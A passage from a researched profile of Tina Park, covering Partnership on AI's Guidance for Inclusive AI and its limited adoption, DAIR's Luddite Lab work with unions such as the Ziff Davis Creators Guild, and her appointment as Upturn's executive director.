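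5. **Assessment.** Participants may disagree. Some might want faster freezes because thieves have copied their cards. The team should check such views against other studies before it generalises from a few people.

The team should also tell participants what it learned and how it will use it, and get their consent before publishing anything that draws on their contributions. Partnership on AI added that companies should tell participants which suggestions they will not adopt. This is probably the most useful advice in the process, because a participant who hears "we kept the automatic freeze" can object or go to a journalist.

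The weakest part is the first choice, where PAI describes narrow-purpose models as having a lower potential for harm across contexts. The number of things a model can do is a poor guide to how badly it can hurt someone. A fraud detector can't write propaganda, but one wrong decision could leave a family without money for food. PAI also classes image recognition as narrow, although that includes facial recognition, which PAI itself cites as a threat to people's autonomy. The later advice covers participants in high-stakes situations, but the tool would be better if its first question were what happens to a person when the model is wrong.

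### Who paid for it

Partnership on AI said that it funded the initiative entirely itself, including staff time and fees for some Task Force members. It also disclosed that the MacArthur Foundation provided a venue and meals for one working session, and that Google paid travel costs so that PAI staff and Task Force members could run the CSCW workshop.

Google also had a researcher on the Task Force and hosted feedback sessions. There is no sign that it softened the text, and a guide for AI companies needs comments from people who work at them. However, companies supplied 53% of PAI's revenue and philanthropy 47%, according to Partnership on AI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), so PAI funding does not make the work independent of the industry that the Guidance is supposed to change.

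### Has it changed anything?

No company seems to have said publicly that it has used the Guidance. In a report, Partnership on AI (PAI) listed it among the year's publications without naming a user, although it credited 18 organisations with submitting case studies on its framework for synthetic media. PAI evidently likes to publicise adoption when it can. The Guidance is in the library of the Digital Government Hub (2024), which shows that people are circulating it, but not that any developer has followed it. Companies often keep user research confidential, so some may have used it without saying so. PAI promised to keep the resource up to date, and others took over that work after Park left in 2025.

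There is more evidence that a similar guide has been used. *Framework Meaningful Engagement 2.0* (2025), from the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), names the chat platform Discord and the City of Amsterdam as having piloted its method. Amsterdam was developing "scan bikes", which use image recognition in public spaces, and ECNL reported that the city built citizens' input into the design. This is ECNL's account of its own method, but it at least identifies a product and a customer. ECNL also helped the city plan and carry out the engagement, which probably makes adoption much more likely than publishing a tool and waiting for companies to find it.

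Research on the wider field gives little reason to think that companies were already doing what Park recommended. *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* (Kallina, Bohné and Singh, 2025) compared 56 guidance documents, some from PAI, with a survey of 130 AI practitioners. In the survey, 28% said their system affected the general public, but only 4% had involved the public in its development. For affected non-users, 32% said their system affected them and 11% had involved them. Practitioners who expected their system to affect a group were not significantly more likely to involve that group. Most of the sample came from a paid survey site, so the exact percentages are somewhat uncertain, but the gaps are large. The study appeared within months of the Guidance, so it is more useful as a baseline than as a test of PAI's advice.

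Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026), including Task Force member Ken Holstein, reviewed 161 studies in *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* and found some improvement. Since 2023, more practitioners had involved users in testing and auditing AI products. That involvement was still mostly indirect, through staff such as user researchers, and came after the team had settled the main features. Park has some reason for hope, because practitioners had begun to use published guidelines. Some said a Google guidebook had helped them see risks to customers that they had overlooked.

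Participation is also rare when developers build the model itself. *Voices in the Loop* (Mushkani, 2026) catalogued 131 projects in which participants had a documented way to influence decisions. Of these, 85 involved participants while defining the problem, but only 16 did so during model training and nine during model development. Universities and nonprofits most often led the projects. The catalogue covers projects with public records and focuses on civic and humanitarian work, so it can't show how often companies involve participants.

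It is harder to establish whether engagement makes AI products better. In *Emerging Practices in Participatory AI Design in Public Sector Innovation*, Saxena, Chambers and colleagues (2025) saw only limited evidence that participatory design leads to responsible AI. Amsterdam's bikes show that a design can include public input. To show that the input improved the result, someone would have to compare the product with what the city would have built without it.

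In its version for beginners, Partnership on AI warned companies that a product may alienate important users if its makers consult the wrong people or nobody. This appeal to self-interest is strongest for consulting customers. Kallina and colleagues found that commercial aims already drive most engagement, while only 11% of practitioners said they involved people to give those affected some control. The company with the fraud software has a much stronger business reason to interview the state agency, which might refuse to buy, than to interview the cardholders, who can't take their food benefits elsewhere.

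## Where has she worked since Partnership on AI, and what does she do now?

Park probably left Partnership on AI (PAI) in the summer of 2025. PAI still listed her as Head of Inclusive Research and Design for its online event on 20 May, *Pathways to Inclusive AI* (2025). By 24 August, the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) listed her on its website, and by November her biography there, *Tina Park*, described the PAI job in the past tense. Neither Park nor PAI seems to have said why she left.

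She then spent about a year in shorter engagements. She was a research associate at DAIR, which the computer scientist Timnit Gebru founded in 2021 after losing her job at Google in a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models. She also advised a group called REAL ML and did research with the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights nonprofit in Washington.

### The Luddite Lab

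At DAIR, Park worked on the Luddite Lab, which helps workers contest AI and automation in their jobs. The original Luddites were English textile workers who smashed machines in the 1810s because employers were using them to undercut skilled labour. According to DAIR's *The Luddite Lab*, the project aimed to build a public hub of case studies and strategies, and to train unions and other worker organisations.

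The hub opened with an online event on 20 May 2026, nine days after Park started at Upturn. The North Carolina Environmental Justice Network advertised the event in *Resist AI with The Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR)*. DAIR lists Park and Sophie Song, who moved to the AI Now Institute, as former members of the team. The current members are Alex Hanna, DAIR's director of research; Adrienne Williams, a community-based researcher; and Hannah Lipstein, a research associate.

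The team drew on dozens of conversations with unionists in industries such as journalism, entertainment and nursing, on published accounts of earlier disputes, and on its own members' experience in the labour movement. DAIR's *Case studies* covers three unions in four studies. One is about journalists at the publisher Ziff Davis, another is about technology staff at the New York Times, and two are about National Nurses United, which teaches its members about new technology and tries to get a committee controlled by registered nurses into every contract. DAIR does not say who wrote each study, so it is unclear which of them Park worked on.

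*Studying Generative AI at Work*, a paper for an August 2026 conference, explains how the Lab produced the studies. The researchers used participatory action research, in which the people under study help to carry out the research, and held twelve sessions with key members of the three unions. They came away with three lessons for other unions:

1. Concentrating only on AI can be a "red herring".
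2. Workers understand best how to fit new tools into their jobs.
3. Unions need to educate their members politically, so that misinformation does not take hold.

The second lesson is close to the basic idea of participatory design. The first is less obvious, but it makes sense for workers such as nurses, whose hospital might use ordinary scheduling software to cut staffing on a ward. A committee with authority over all new technology could address that problem, but a campaign against generative AI would not.

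The Lab picked campaigns that had won something, and it worked with the people who led them. Its studies help show how a union can win, but they can't show how often the same tactics fail.

### What the Ziff Davis journalists won

The Ziff Davis case is the easiest to follow because the union and the press also described it. The Ziff Davis Creators Guild represents editorial staff at Lifehacker, PCMag and Mashable. It belongs to the Communications Workers of America (CWA), which published its own account, *Ziff Davis Creators Guild (ZDCG) 2024 Contract Negotiations on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The journalists signed their first contract in 2021. Before negotiating the next one, their bargaining committee identified AI as an important issue because other publishers had used it to produce poor articles without telling readers. CWA cited Sports Illustrated and USA Today, where AI-generated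 articles had appeared under fake bylines.

The tentative July 2024 contract barred the company from laying off any union member or cutting anyone's base salary as a result of its publications using generative AI. A spokesperson for the journalists' union in New York told Nieman Lab that this was "exceptionally protective of jobs and pay" compared with the union's other contracts.

Workers can enforce a clause like this, unlike PAI's guidance, which companies are free to ignore. If PCMag replaced the writer of its laptop comparisons with a chatbot, the union could file a grievance, and an arbitrator could order the company to rehire the writer.

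But the writer would have to show that AI was the cause. The company might answer that it was losing advertising revenue, which would be believable at most publishers. The ban might not cover a vacancy that the company left unfilled because a chatbot could do the work. It also wouldn't help if readers stopped visiting PCMag because a search engine's AI answered their questions, since that AI would belong to another company.

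### Against "upskilling"

Park also co-wrote an article for Tech Policy Press, an online magazine on technology and democracy. *Don't Be Fooled By Trump's Plan To 'Upskill' Workers* (Hanna, Park and Song, 2025) responded to the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, which promised to retrain workers for an AI-driven economy. It seems to be her only article there.

The three writers objected to the view that AI will take over more and more tasks, so workers must learn to use it or move to other jobs. They pointed out that Democrats and unions say much the same as Trump. The American Federation of Teachers, for example, had just announced a $23 million deal with Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic for an academy to train teachers in AI. Hanna and her co-authors thought that talk of "upskilling" makes the changes seem inevitable and puts the blame on workers who lose out for failing to keep up.

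They agreed that AI was costing people their jobs, but denied that this was because it could do the work well enough. In their view, companies were laying people off to save money, to free up cash for AI projects and to impress investors. The staff who remained then had to do more work in less time. Their evidence that the tools did not work well came mainly from two studies:

- A study of 25,000 Danish workers in jobs open to automation found that language models saved only 2.8% of working time, or a little over an hour in a 40-hour week. The tools also created new tasks for 8.4% of the workers, some of whom did not use them.
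- In a randomised trial, experienced open-source programmers expected AI assistants to cut the time they spent on coding tasks by 20%. They took 19% longer. A job that would have taken 100 minutes took 119 instead of the 80 they expected.

These were fair studies to cite in August 2025, but the programming result is now badly out of date. AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and AI writes most of the code at the leading labs. The studies also included little about why companies were cutting jobs. To show that AI spending, rather than AI's usefulness or an ordinary fall in sales, caused a layoff, someone would need to look at how the company made that decision.

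The article's main recommendation holds up much better, because it doesn't depend on the tools being bad. Hanna and colleagues wanted workers, backed by legal protections, to decide whether and how to use tools that will change their work. A journalist needs the Ziff Davis clause more if a chatbot can write a good laptop review than if it can't. Retraining may still help someone who has already lost a job, though, and a union can bargain for both retraining and control over new technology.

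The hub has one primer, on myths about generative AI, productivity and job displacement. DAIR's *Primers* offers it in full and as a two-page summary. Its subject is so close to the article's that both may well have come out of the same research.

### Insurance and REAL ML

When Upturn announced Park's appointment, it called her a "strategic consultant" to REAL ML but did not describe her work there. It also mentioned her qualitative research with the Center for Democracy & Technology on the insurance industry's impact on AI. The Center does not seem to have published the study, so its findings and exact method are unknown.

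Insurers could influence AI much as they influence fire safety. A company that insures warehouses can charge more for one without sprinklers, or refuse to cover it. Similarly, if a hospital wants to use AI to decide which patients a doctor sees first, its insurer could refuse to cover the AI's mistakes unless the hospital tests the system on its own patients and keeps a nurse in charge of the final decision. The hospital would then have a financial reason to take care, which voluntary guidance rarely provides.

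However, an insurer wants to avoid paying claims, which only partly overlaps with avoiding harm. It has little reason to worry about a patient who waits too long and never learns why, because that patient won't sue. It would be useful to know whether Park found insurers asking about such harms.

### Upturn

Harlan Yu co-founded Upturn in 2011 and led it for nearly 15 years. Upturn investigates how technology affects people's access to housing, jobs, credit and public benefits, and how police and criminal courts use it. As Upturn's *Our Work* shows, the organization publishes research and uses it in testimony, regulatory filings, legal briefs and campaigns with other groups.

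Upturn has studied police phone searches, for example. American police use forensic tools that copy everything on a phone, including emails, photos and location data, so that officers can search it. Upturn asked the New York Police Department for records of how it used these tools, and sued in December 2019 after the department refused. In October 2020, Upturn published *Mass Extraction*, which it described as the most comprehensive study of the practice in the United States.

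Upturn also works on tenant screening, which is close to Park's early research on housing. Landlords often buy reports on applicants from screening companies, and the reports can include old eviction cases. Even a case that a tenant won may count against her when she applies for her next flat. In 2021 Upturn urged the District of Columbia's council to seal every eviction record automatically as soon as a landlord files the case.

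Yu announced in October 2025 that he would step down in June 2026. Upturn (2025) sought a successor with experience raising money from institutions, a collaborative leadership style and a background in social change organisations. Applications closed on 24 November. Upturn announced Park's appointment on 17 April 2026, and she started on 11 May, which left a few weeks for a handover if Yu left as planned. Gabrielle Rejouis, the board's secretary, praised Park's organising experience and her analysis of power.

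In her statement, Park said she wanted to advance civil rights and hold powerful interests accountable for the harm digital technologies do. She said she saw the "devastating consequences" of unchecked technology every day, "from the streets of Minneapolis to Gaza". She did not name a specific technology or set out new plans for Upturn.

She does not seem to have commented publicly on Upturn's work since then. Upturn's paper *The Fair Lending Model* is dated 1 June 2026, only three weeks after she arrived, so the staff had probably done most of the work under Yu. Upturn's staff page, *Tina M. Park*, lists her as Executive Director, and DAIR also gives that as her current job.

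### Who the work is for

Park's largest project at PAI was a guide for technologists on consulting the public. Since leaving, she has mostly worked for people who want to pressure technology companies or the employers and public bodies that buy from them.

| | PAI's Guidance for Inclusive AI | Luddite Lab hub | Upturn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main audience | Staff who build AI at companies | Unions, labour organisations and organisers | Lawmakers, regulators, courts and civil rights groups |
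| What it offers | Advice on consulting the public | Case studies, toolkits and examples of contract language | Research, testimony and legal briefs |
| What a company risks by refusing | A worse product or bad publicity | A dispute with its workers or a breach of contract | An investigation, a lawsuit or a new law |

The new audience wants different material. In DAIR's *Resource Library*, the Luddite Lab explained that it looks for resources organisers can act on and typically avoids general statements of principles. The nine value statements in PAI's Guidance are more practical than most, but a shop steward negotiating next week needs a clause to propose.

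Workers with a union can come much closer to inclusion as Park defined it in 2020, because they share in decisions and can enforce the result. But only about one in ten American workers belongs to a union. The Luddite Lab's library has toolkits for people without a union, who can organise but have no contract to enforce. Unions also represent only their own members. Nurses may well object to software that endangers patients, but the patients take no part in the negotiations.

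Upturn is better placed to help such people. If the fraud detector in the earlier example wrongly froze people's food benefit cards, Upturn could document the freezes and take the evidence to a regulator, even if the company wouldn't listen. It has used this approach before, in a discrimination charge against Meta and a complaint to the Federal Trade Commission about Deloitte. But cardholders don't choose Upturn's priorities either, so the question Park used to ask companies, about how much say affected people have, also applies to Upturn.

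Park's work at PAI and her work at Upturn partly overlap. Upturn sometimes works with companies. In 2016, it belonged to a coalition that advised Google on its ban on payday loan ads. At PAI, Park had interviewed advocates for gig workers and undocumented workers, and the Guidance warned companies that participation could not fix a harmful product.

The simplest explanation for Park's move is that she kept most of her views and went to organisations with more freedom to act on them. In early 2025, while still at PAI, she had already called for ways to hold decision-makers to their promises. Five years at PAI may have convinced her that advice to companies doesn't work, but she does not seem to have said so, her new employers have different purposes, and she wrote the article on upskilling with two colleagues from DAIR.
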